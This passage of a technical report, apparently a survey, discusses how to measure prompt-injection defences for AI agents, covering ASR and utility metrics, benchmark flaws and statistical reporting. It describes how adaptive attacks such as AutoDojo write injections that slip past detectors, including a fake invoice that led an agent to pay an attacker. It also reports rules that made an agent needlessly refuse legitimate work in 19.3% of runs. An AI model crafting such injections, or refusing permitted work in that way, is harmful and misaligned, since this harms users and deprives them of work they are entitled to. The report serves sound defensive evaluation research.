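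If U is the share of attacked runs in which the user's task is completed and A is the ASR, secure completion is at least U − A (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of U and 100% − A.

Published results suggest that AgentDojo's software doesn't enforce the stricter definition. The benchmark checks the user's task and the attacker's goal separately, so a run can pass both. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, GPT-4o with no defence had a utility under attack of 50.01% and an ASR of 57.69%. These add up to 107.7%, so at least 7.7% of the runs must have completed both tasks.

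The range for secure completion can be wide enough to change how large a defence's advantage appears:

| Defence, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | User's task completed | ASR | Possible secure completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.01% | 57.69% | 0–42.3% |
| Delimiters | 55.64% | 41.65% | 14.0–55.6% |
| Repeated request | 67.25% | 27.82% | 39.4–67.3% |
| Tool-output firewall | 69.15% | 0.00% | 69.2% |

The firewall's utility under attack is about two points higher than that of repeating the user's request. Its lead on secure completion could be anywhere from two to 30 points, and calculating the exact figure would require the run records because the two averages aren't enough.

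Attack success has several definitions too. Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, DirectInject, plants instructions in a document that the user supplies and counts any call to the attacker's tool as a success, whatever the arguments. AgentDojo requires the correct arguments. Some tests of Agent Security Bench (ASB) count any call to the attacker's tool, while others also require that the agent didn't refuse.

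The number of attempts per case can matter even more. On DirectInject, Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 12.2% against Kimi-K2.6 for three attack templates. Their main results show 80.4% for the same model, but there they count a case as compromised if any of seven templates works. The two experiments use different sets of templates, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole gap. A reader who saw both numbers labeled only "ASR" might think they described different models.

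The set of cases also varies between papers. The first version of AgentDojo has 629 attacked cases, while *Indirect Prompt Injections* uses 949, Ma and colleagues use 389, and Zhang and colleagues use 130 for their fixed attacks. Mu and colleagues report results only for the easiest tasks.

### Averages that hide the losses

An average score can look good because of one kind of task, even when another kind fails almost completely. The *LeanGuard* results show how large the gap between task types can be.

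LeanGuard is an action gate with rules written in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In the DTap tests, the rules let the agent read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. This cut the success rate of direct injections, which come from the user's side, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect injections from 22.3% to 3.8%.

In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require a change, the agents completed about 75% of tasks with or without the gate. But across all seven business areas, completion fell from 53.1% without the gate to 12.5% with it. Assuming each area counts equally, completion outside telecom fell from about 49% to about 2%.

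The paper's abstract pairs the drop in direct attacks across all seven areas with the unchanged completion rate for telecom alone. Both figures are correct, but pairing them makes the trade-off look much better than it was in most areas. The fair comparison would have used telecom's own drop in direct attacks, which was also large, from 55.1% to 2.4%. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only setting overstates the protection a more practical policy would give.

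That setting caused the loss, and a different policy can avoid most of it. On τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark, the rules allowed changes that met the company's policy, and LeanGuard told the agent why it had refused a call. Task completion was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

LeanGuard checks tool calls but not the agent's replies, so its low average attack success rate (ASR) on DTap can also be misleading about attacks whose harm is in the reply. These attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

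Changing the benchmark can reveal a loss, just as breaking down an average can. Progent is a defence that restricts the agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered benign utility by at most seven points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without Progent and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 36.7%. With Progent, both completed less than 7%.

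Ma and colleagues also divided the user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content:

- **Fully specified:** the user gives the action and all its details, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street".
- **Details left open:** the user names the action, but the agent has to find the amount or recipient, as when it pays a bill.
- **Action left open:** the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, such as everything on a to-do list.

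In one experiment, PIGuard, the detector from Liu's replay study, removed suspicious sentences from tool outputs. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of all cases, but the rate was 17.3% when the user had specified everything and 54.2% when the user had left the action open.

Only 24 of the 389 attacked cases were of the last kind, so they had little effect on the average and are too few for a precise estimate. The pattern also disappeared in one of AgentDyn's three settings. Still, someone who mainly gives an agent to-do lists should expect less protection than the average implies.

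A defense's effect on utility can also vary by task. Showing tool outputs as images lowered three models' scores on τ²-bench by only one or two points each. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6's score did not change. Misreading does more harm in code editing because one wrong character can ruin a correct change. The coding benchmark had only 100 tasks, so chance may account for some of these losses.

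### Faults in the benchmarks

Some scores mislead because the benchmark is flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* identifies two faults in AgentDojo that lower utility under attack. The first is that some injections overwrite information the agent needs, as in the bill example from the first section, so those runs fail however well the agent or its defence performs.

The second fault is that some checks are too strict. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send it to a colleague. The check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the correct summary and also a second message fails. A few tasks therefore penalise side effects while others ignore them, which makes the definition of utility under attack even less consistent.

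In a rerun with both faults corrected and no defence, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. The paper describes this as an improvement of more than 18%, which is the relative change; the absolute change is 11.3 percentage points. That is large enough to matter when comparing defences, particularly those that let the agent keep working, because they depend on the task still being possible.

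The U.S. AI Safety Institute's extended version of AgentDojo also fixes bugs and removes some low-quality tasks, and most of its bug fixes are now in the original. An unexplained difference between two papers' scores may therefore come from the versions of AgentDojo they used.

Agent Security Bench has a more serious problem. It adds the attacker's tool to the small set of tools available for each step, even if the agent didn't select it, then counts any call to that tool as a successful attack. When GPT-4o could choose from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

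The original design is a poor measure of indirect prompt injection, because most of the attacks succeeded only when the benchmark gave the agent the malicious tool. The design might suit a deployment where such a tool is already installed.

ASB's utility score depends only on whether the agent called the expected tools, and those tools return the same answers whatever the agent asks, so an agent can get full marks by calling every tool in any order. According to the paper, the score is zero whenever the agent calls the attacker's tool, but the paper's figures for undefended GPT-4o, 68.75% for both utility under attack and ASR, are impossible under that rule.

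These faults weaken some of the earlier comparisons between ending a run and returning feedback, because ToolSafe and Tri-Guard were both tested on ASB. ToolSafe's AgentDojo results do not have the forced-tool problem. Sun and colleagues adapted ASB before testing Tri-Guard, so it is unclear how the faults affect their results.

InjecAgent, another common benchmark, has no utility score, so a defence that blocked every tool output would score perfectly on it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* recommends that researchers stop using InjecAgent and ASB to evaluate security.

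Tool names can also change a result. Many of ASB's malicious tools have names that make the attack obvious, such as "DNSPoisoning". In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) replaced these with neutral names while keeping the harmful action and the scoring rules the same. ASR rose by 11.67 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.21 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. ASB's tool names therefore make agents look more secure, which is the opposite of the effect of forcing those tools on the agent.

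A security score alone can fail to show a loss of utility. When Karamchandani and colleagues gave an ordinary AgentDojo tool a threatening name, the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini changed by only half a point, which could easily be chance, but the model's benign utility fell by 5.36 points on tasks that required the tool.

Neutral wording can also change a score. On MCPTox, a benchmark that hides attacks in tool descriptions, a threatening name reduced GPT-5-mini's attack success rate by 11.00 points, while a neutral name of similar length and format reduced it by 8.54 points. Even a harmless change to the benchmark may therefore erase a difference of a few points between two defences.

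### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Most of the tests in this report use attacks that the researchers wrote in advance. When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, they warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack and little else. They designed the benchmark so that other researchers could add new attacks.

AutoDojo automates this by adapting the injection to each defended agent:

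1. It tries some existing attacks and ranks them by how many user tasks they hijack.
2. A language model studies the ranking and suggests why some worked better than others.
3. The model writes a new injection, and AutoDojo tries it on the agent and adds the result to the ranking.
4. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the new injection with the most successes.

The attacker sees only how often each injection succeeds, not which defence is in place or how it works. This is a fairly weak attacker, so a defence should be able to withstand it.

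Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a frontier model that already resisted most of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Using PIGuard to remove suspicious sentences reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.0%, but also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of about 20 of the 57 tasks. When AutoDojo adapted its attacks, ASR rose to 8.2%, and to 13.2% in banking. Both rates are higher than the fixed attack's rate against the same model with no defence.

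That does not make PIGuard useless, because adaptive attacks might have succeeded even more often without it. GPT-4o-mini allows a clearer comparison:

| Defence, GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard appears to stop every hijack when tested against the fixed attack, but a little under half against the adaptive one. It also beats ProtectAI against the fixed attack but loses to it against the adaptive one. Detector rankings therefore don't hold reliably when the attacker adapts, just as they didn't carry over between benchmarks in Liu's study.

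Ma and colleagues describe one of these failures in the bill-payment task. PIGuard removed the standard injection, which openly gave the agent orders. AutoDojo instead produced text that looked like an ordinary invoice with updated payment details and contained no obvious instruction for the detector to find. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

But AgentDojo's overwriting fault may have made this attack easier. The injection had replaced the real charges, so the agent had no real bill to compare with the false one. It might have noticed the conflict in a real file containing both. An ASR measured with adaptive attacks can therefore have the same faults as one measured with fixed attacks if it comes from the same benchmark.

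Defences that limit actions generally did better than those that screen text. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which checks where the important values in a tool call came from, kept ASR at or below 11% for every type of request on AgentDojo. Their losses in benign utility varied much more. DRIFT lost 25 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lost at most seven with any model.

Even a test with adaptive attacks can underestimate what attackers can do. Doubling AutoDojo's budget from six rounds to 12 raised ASR against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. But when the attacking model could see PIGuard's scores, ASR fell to 23.4%, because the model wrote text that passed the detector but was worse at persuading the agent. Ma and colleagues also cite work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defences pushed ASR back above 90% against many of them.

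### Adaptive attacks can also reveal a larger benefit

Fixed attacks can also understate how much a defence helps, because if the undefended agent already resists them, the defence has almost nothing to improve. In the table below, Zhang and colleagues compare ordinary text with text shown as pictures.

| Agent's model | Fixed attacks: text | Fixed attacks: pictures | Adaptive attacks: text | Adaptive attacks: pictures |
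|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |

For Claude Haiku, the defence appears to add almost no protection against the fixed attacks, but it prevents most of the adaptive ones. For Gemini, it appears to stop nearly half of the fixed attacks but fails almost completely against the adaptive ones. A buyer who saw only the first two columns would make the wrong decision about both models.

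The table's fixed-attack and adaptive-attack figures aren't directly comparable. The fixed attacks cover all four AgentDojo settings, while the adaptive ones cover only banking. The adaptive figures also count a case as compromised if any attack from a large pool succeeds. That pool came from two automated methods and seven expert testers, who spent 144 hours on it at a cost of about $20,000.

Those testers submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 (13%) worked against at least one model. That rate is closer to the risk from a stranger who plants one piece of text and doesn't try again. The pooled figures in the table are more relevant to a company whose agent reads messages from anyone.

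As with false alarms, observing no successful attacks in a test doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If 720 independent attacks all fail, the true rate could still be about 0.4%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

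## How should security and utility be reported together?

An attacked run can end in four ways, because the agent may or may not complete the user's task and may or may not carry out the attacker's goal. Readers can calculate most of the scores used so far from counts of these four outcomes, but they can't recover the counts from only the average rates of task completion and attack success.

Mayoral-Vilches gives enough detail to fill in the counts for two unguarded models. Each model attempted 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks per task, or 64 attacked runs.

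| User's task | Attacker's goal | Qwen3.5-4B | alias3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Not done | 35 | 48 |
| Done | Done | 8 | 7 |
| Not done | Done | 10 | 0 |
| Not done | Not done | 11 | 9 |

The top row shows secure completion, 55% for Qwen and 75% for alias3-mini. Adding the second row to the top row gives utility under attack in its looser sense, 67% and 86%. The two middle rows add up to the attack success rate (ASR), 28% and 11%.

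The counts also show how often the agent finished the user's task in hijacked runs, which the averages don't. Whenever an attacker hijacked alias3-mini, the agent still finished the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Qwen left the task unfinished in more than half of its hijacked runs, which someone might notice.

### Stopped runs and waiting runs

The bottom row mixes agents that failed on their own with runs that the defence stopped. Mayoral-Vilches also tested his smaller alias3-micro model with a guard that looks for fixed text patterns. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 user tasks, down from 42 without the guard. The other 46 runs belong in the bottom row, and counting stopped runs separately would show how many of them the guard ended.

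Stopped runs can belong in other rows too. If the software ends a run just after the agent has paid the attacker, the attack has still succeeded, so it is best to count the stops within each row.

A run that is waiting for human review has no final outcome yet, so it belongs in a separate category. Counting it as a failed attack would assume that the reviewer always stops the attack.

Some agents stop acting even when the defence doesn't formally block anything. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a defence that alters a model's internal state as it reads tool output, and checks for this problem. The defended agent must not fail to act on ordinary requests more often than the undefended agent does. A defence that reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by making the agent refuse to act fails this check.

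### Testing the same tasks with and without the defence

The fairest way to measure how much a defence reduces utility is to run the same tasks with and without it. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without the defence and 74 of 100 with it. If each run used different tasks, the 95% interval for the change in completion rate would be about −18 to +6 percentage points. If both runs used the same tasks, and the agent completed eight of them only without the defence and two only with it, the interval would be about −12 to 0. The second interval is narrower because pairing removes the variation in task difficulty.

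Repeated runs of one task are not independent, and neither are several attacks on it. AgentDojo's 629 attacked cases come from only 97 user tasks, so treating them as 629 separate pieces of evidence would make the result look too precise. Resampling by task, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap, avoids this:

1. Draw tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set.
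2. For each task drawn, take all of its runs, both with and without the defence.
3. Calculate the difference between the two conditions.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

*Compared to What?* (2026) specifies the same pairing in step 2, where both conditions use the same drawn cases. *ETA* (2026), which tests a change to the agent loop, resamples whole tasks 20,000 times and warns that treating an agent's turns as independent would make the interval too narrow.

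*ETA* also used a test in which few tasks succeeded, only 26 to 30 of 155 in each condition, so it counted correct actions instead, which gave 692 scored events. This makes small changes easier to detect, but an agent may get nine of ten actions right and still fail to pay the user's bill. Action counts are therefore useful alongside task completion but are a poor replacement for it.

### A loss that might be zero, or might be large

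*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) is a good test of how to read such an interval. It turns records of coding agents' past failures into 15 rules, each with a condition, an exception and a safer alternative. The agent loads the relevant rules before it acts, but nothing enforces them, so they work like a warning that appears only for certain kinds of work.

Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task included one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. These steps were in the task instructions, not in tool output, so the study's method is useful here but its results are not evidence about indirect prompt injection.

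| Result | Without the rules | With the rules | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 (−17.0 to +3.0) |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused | 0.0% | 19.3% | +19.3 (+12.7 to +26.7) |
| Everything handled correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (+5.3 to +21.7) |

Dai and Wang resampled by task. If they had treated the 600 runs as independent, the interval for legitimate work would have been about −15 to +1, which is a fifth narrower.

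They describe the seven-point fall as "not statistically significant" and say it gives no evidence of a systematic reduction. The first statement is correct, but a reader could easily take the second to mean that the rules have no effect on utility. The interval includes both zero and a loss of 17 points, which would be about a third of the legitimate work the agent completed without the rules. The test was too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

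The refusals are stronger evidence that the rules reduce utility. Reviewers found 58 runs with the rules in which the agent refused or abandoned work it could safely have done, and none without them. The reviewers could see which runs used the rules, which may have affected their judgement.

Dai and Wang also had the reviewers judge what the rules had done in each of the 300 runs that used them:

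| Effect of the rules | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 | 33.3% |
| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 | 9.7% |
| No effect | 139 | 46.3% |
| Legitimate work lost, with no effect on safety | 25 | 8.3% |
| Less safe only | 6 | 2.0% |
| Less safe, and legitimate work lost | 1 | 0.3% |

This joint classification shows that the agent did not become safer only by doing less, because 100 of the 129 safety gains came with no loss of legitimate work. It also shows that 55 runs lost legitimate work, but the number of runs that completed all of it fell by only 21. Chance differences between runs may explain some of the gap. The rules may also have helped the agent finish work in other runs. The classification has no category for such runs, so a team that copies the method should add one.

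### Setting the largest acceptable loss in advance

Testing whether the loss is small enough to accept is more useful than testing whether it differs from zero. Medical researchers do this with a non-inferiority test, in which they first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the same method to compare decision models. It defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice and requires it to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

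The interval then gives one of three answers:

- If the whole interval is better than the margin, the loss is acceptable.
- If the whole interval is worse than the margin, the loss is too large.
- If the interval includes the margin, the test has not settled the question.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) gives a clinical example, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The researchers would accept at most eight percentage points of extra risk. They found a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the treatment passed.

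With the same eight-point margin, Dai and Wang's rules would get the third answer, because the loss could be well over eight points or there could be none. The rules would pass only if the team had been willing to lose more than 17 points.

An eight-point margin has no special status for AI agents, and a team can base its own on costs. When attacks are rare, a defence breaks even if it loses about this share of ordinary tasks:

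share of tasks attacked × fall in ASR × (harm of a hijack ÷ value of a task)

Suppose attackers target 1 task in 1,000, the defence lowers ASR by 30 points, and a hijack does as much harm as 200 failed tasks. The break-even loss in task success is 0.001 × 0.30 × 200 = 0.06, or six points. A defence that loses that much would have no net benefit, so the margin should be smaller, perhaps three points.

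*ETA* sets its margin to the largest difference it measures between conditions that should not change the model's decisions. Comparing the undefended agent with itself in this way is a useful check because it shows how much the score moves by chance. But if that noise sets the margin, a noisier test would permit a larger loss.

Ruling out a small loss of utility takes many tasks. Suppose a defence changes the outcome of 10% of tasks, half for the better and half for the worse. With AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the change in utility would extend about six points on either side of zero, too wide to rule out a three-point loss. Narrowing it to three points on either side would take about 430 tasks. Repeating the same 97 tasks would reduce the noise from the agent, but it wouldn't make the set of tasks more representative.

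### Security–utility curves

If a defence has an adjustable setting, its ASR and benign utility depend on that setting. For example, a stricter detector threshold may stop more attacks but also interrupt more work. A team can test the same tasks at several settings, plot benign utility against ASR, and choose the point on the curve that suits it.

The setting can also be something other than a threshold. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a developer can adjust a single number when running the model to move its behaviour between that of the original model and that of a version trained to resist injections. As the number rises, ASR generally falls and average utility changes little.

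A detector's curve, which plots attacks caught against false alarms, doesn't show the effect on the user. In Mayoral-Vilches's document test, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raised detections from 21 to 88 of 165 attacks, with no false alarms on 70 harmless documents. But every poisoned document also contained facts that the user needed, so withholding the 88 flagged documents would leave up to 88 tasks unfinished.

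One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on both security and utility and better on at least one. Mayoral-Vilches compared two guards for alias3-micro on AgentDojo. One used a quick score, and the other had the model write an answer. With the quick score, 4 of 64 attacks got through and the agent completed 13 of 32 ordinary tasks. With the written answer, 2 attacks got through and the agent completed 22 tasks. The guard that used a written answer therefore dominates, though it would be slower, and the difference of two attacks could be chance.

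*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compares more defences, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text. The paper's own system, also called Kairos, checks what an agent does to files and networks. If its rules can't settle whether an action is safe, it usually holds back the effects while the agent continues, and a language model later decides whether to release them.

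| Defence, GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Text marked as untrusted | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Repeated request | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

On ASR and benign utility, Kairos dominates everything here except CaMeL and the repeated request. CaMeL stops slightly more attacks, and the agent completes slightly more tasks with the repeated request. That second lead is only two or three tasks, and Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so it could disappear in a second run.

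In a version of Kairos that refuses uncertain actions immediately, ASR stayed about the same, but benign utility fell to 42.7%. Holding these actions for a later decision therefore preserved about half of the agent's ordinary work without measurably weakening security.

One defence may dominate another on some benchmarks but not on others. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains three defences that change the model itself: its own and two earlier ones, SecAlign and ASIDE. It varies the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) to get a range of trade-offs. Its own method dominates SecAlign on AgentDojo and WASP, the browser-agent benchmark, but only matches it on AgentDyn and an email benchmark.

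No change of threshold can separate an attack from a legitimate case that looks identical to the defence. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves this. If the defence allows both with probability p, it wrongly allows the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to one. An invoice with changed bank details is a plausible example, since the supplier may really have changed banks. Only new information can help, such as confirmation from the supplier by phone.

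The best point on the curve depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as in the cost model for a single flag. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that two companies could therefore agree on how likely a passage is to be unsafe and both be right to handle it in different ways.

### What a single score hides

Some benchmarks combine security and utility in one number. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) multiplies performance without attacks by the share of attacks that fail, and calls the result net resilient performance (NRP):

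NRP = benign utility × (1 − ASR)

In its example, an agent with 80% utility and an ASR of 30% scores 56%. But very different agents can get the same score. The last two columns below assume 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are attacked.

| Agent | Benign utility | ASR | NRP | Ordinary tasks failed | Hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 40% | 54% | 990 | 40 |
| Q | 60% | 10% | 54% | 3,960 | 10 |
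| R | 54% | 0% | 54% | 4,554 | 0 |

If hijacks and failed tasks are the only losses counted, P is best when a hijack does less than about 89 times as much harm as a failed task, and R is best above that. Q is never best, although neither P nor R dominates it.

NRP can also rank an undefended agent above a defended one. Hempel and colleagues use it as their main measure, and their undefended GPT-4.1 agent scores 43.8, while the agent with CaMeL scores 37.9. Yet attackers hijacked the undefended agent in nearly half of the attacked runs and the agent with CaMeL in about 1 in 500. That ranking is a poor guide for a company whose agent makes payments.

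The ranking also depends on which version of the formula is used. ASB defines performance without attacks as performance free from "attacks or defenses". Taken literally, that means using the undefended agent's utility, so the work that a defence prevents would never affect the score. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) keeps the name NRP but uses utility under attack in place of benign utility. *AgentAntibody* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of utility under attack and the share of attacks that fail. Applied to Hempel and colleagues' results, these formulas give:

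| Combined score | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility with the defence × (1 − ASR) | 43.8 | 37.9 |
| Benign utility without the defence × (1 − ASR) | 43.8 | 82.5 |
| Utility under attack × (1 − ASR) | 31.7 | 40.6 |
| Harmonic mean of utility under attack and (1 − ASR) | 56.2 | 57.8 |

CaMeL loses by six points, wins by 39, wins by nine or roughly ties, although the agents' behaviour is the same in every row.

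Each formula also implicitly sets how much a drop in ASR counts relative to a gain in benign utility. Under the NRP formula that Hempel and colleagues use, lowering the undefended agent's ASR by one point counts as much as raising its benign utility by about 1.6 points. For CaMeL, the equivalent gain is about 0.4 points. The actual relative value depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do, and the formula includes neither.

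*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) recommends reporting robustness, utility and cost separately. In its tests, a defensive prompt made all ten models more robust but less useful, and the most robust model was not the most useful one. A combined score does little harm when used to sort a long list, if its parts appear beside it, but it shouldn't be the basis for choosing which defence to deploy.

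### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A team compares two defences that use the same detector. Defence A ends the run when the detector flags an output. Defence B warns the agent, then asks a person for approval if the agent tries to take a consequential action. Before testing, the team decides to accept at most a five-point loss in benign utility.

The team runs 400 ordinary tasks in each condition, including legitimate requests that resemble attacks:

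| Ordinary tasks | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 82.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| Change in points (95% interval) | – | −14.0 (−17.7 to −10.3) | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| Blocked-task rate | – | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| Runs stopped by the defence | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Runs still waiting for a person | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Requests to a person, per 100 tasks | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Typical added delay | – | 0.5 seconds | 1 second, or 6 minutes if a person is asked |
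| Model cost per task | $0.160 | $0.145 | $0.168 |
| Cost per completed task, at $2 per request to a person | $0.20 | $0.21 | $0.36 |

It then attacks 100 of the tasks with five attacker goals each, for 500 runs per condition. The main attacks adapt to each defence over six rounds, and the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded.

| Attacked runs | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
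|---|---|---|---|
| Task done, attack not done | 190 | 48 | 315 |
| Both done | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Attack done, task not done | 140 | 20 | 25 |
| Neither done | 110 | 422 | 140 |
| Stopped by the defence (included in "neither") | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Waiting for a person (included in "neither") | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| ASR, adaptive attacks | 40.0% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| ASR, fixed attacks | 32.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Requests to a person, per 100 runs | 0 | 0 | 40 |

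The two defences have almost equal blocked-task rates because they use the same detector, but their responses to flagged output have very different effects on benign utility. Defence A's loss is clearly above the five-point limit, and Defence B's is within it.

Defence A appears to cost less per task than no defence, because a run that stops early uses less computing. Dividing the total cost by the number of completed tasks corrects for this. Dai and Wang's rules also look better by this measure. The average run cost $0.158 without the rules and $0.162 with them, but the cost per fully successful run fell from about $0.73 to $0.46. For Defence B, people's time costs much more than the extra computing.

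Defence A let through 30 adaptive attacks and Defence B let through 45. Defence B's attack success rate was three points higher, but resampling by task gives an interval of −0.5 to +6.5 points for that difference, so it isn't certain that Defence A stops more attacks.

Defence B's result also depends on its reviewers, who approved 15 of the 80 harmful requests they answered. Its ASR would have been 6.0% if they had rejected all 80 and 22.0% if they had approved them all.

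If 1% of 10,000 tasks were attacked, Defence B would complete about 1,240 more tasks than Defence A and allow about three more hijacks. Ignoring the reviewers' time, Defence A would be better only if a hijack did more than about 400 times as much harm as a failed task. If the reviewers approved everything, Defence B would allow about 16 more hijacks than Defence A, and Defence A would be better if a hijack did more than about 80 times as much harm.
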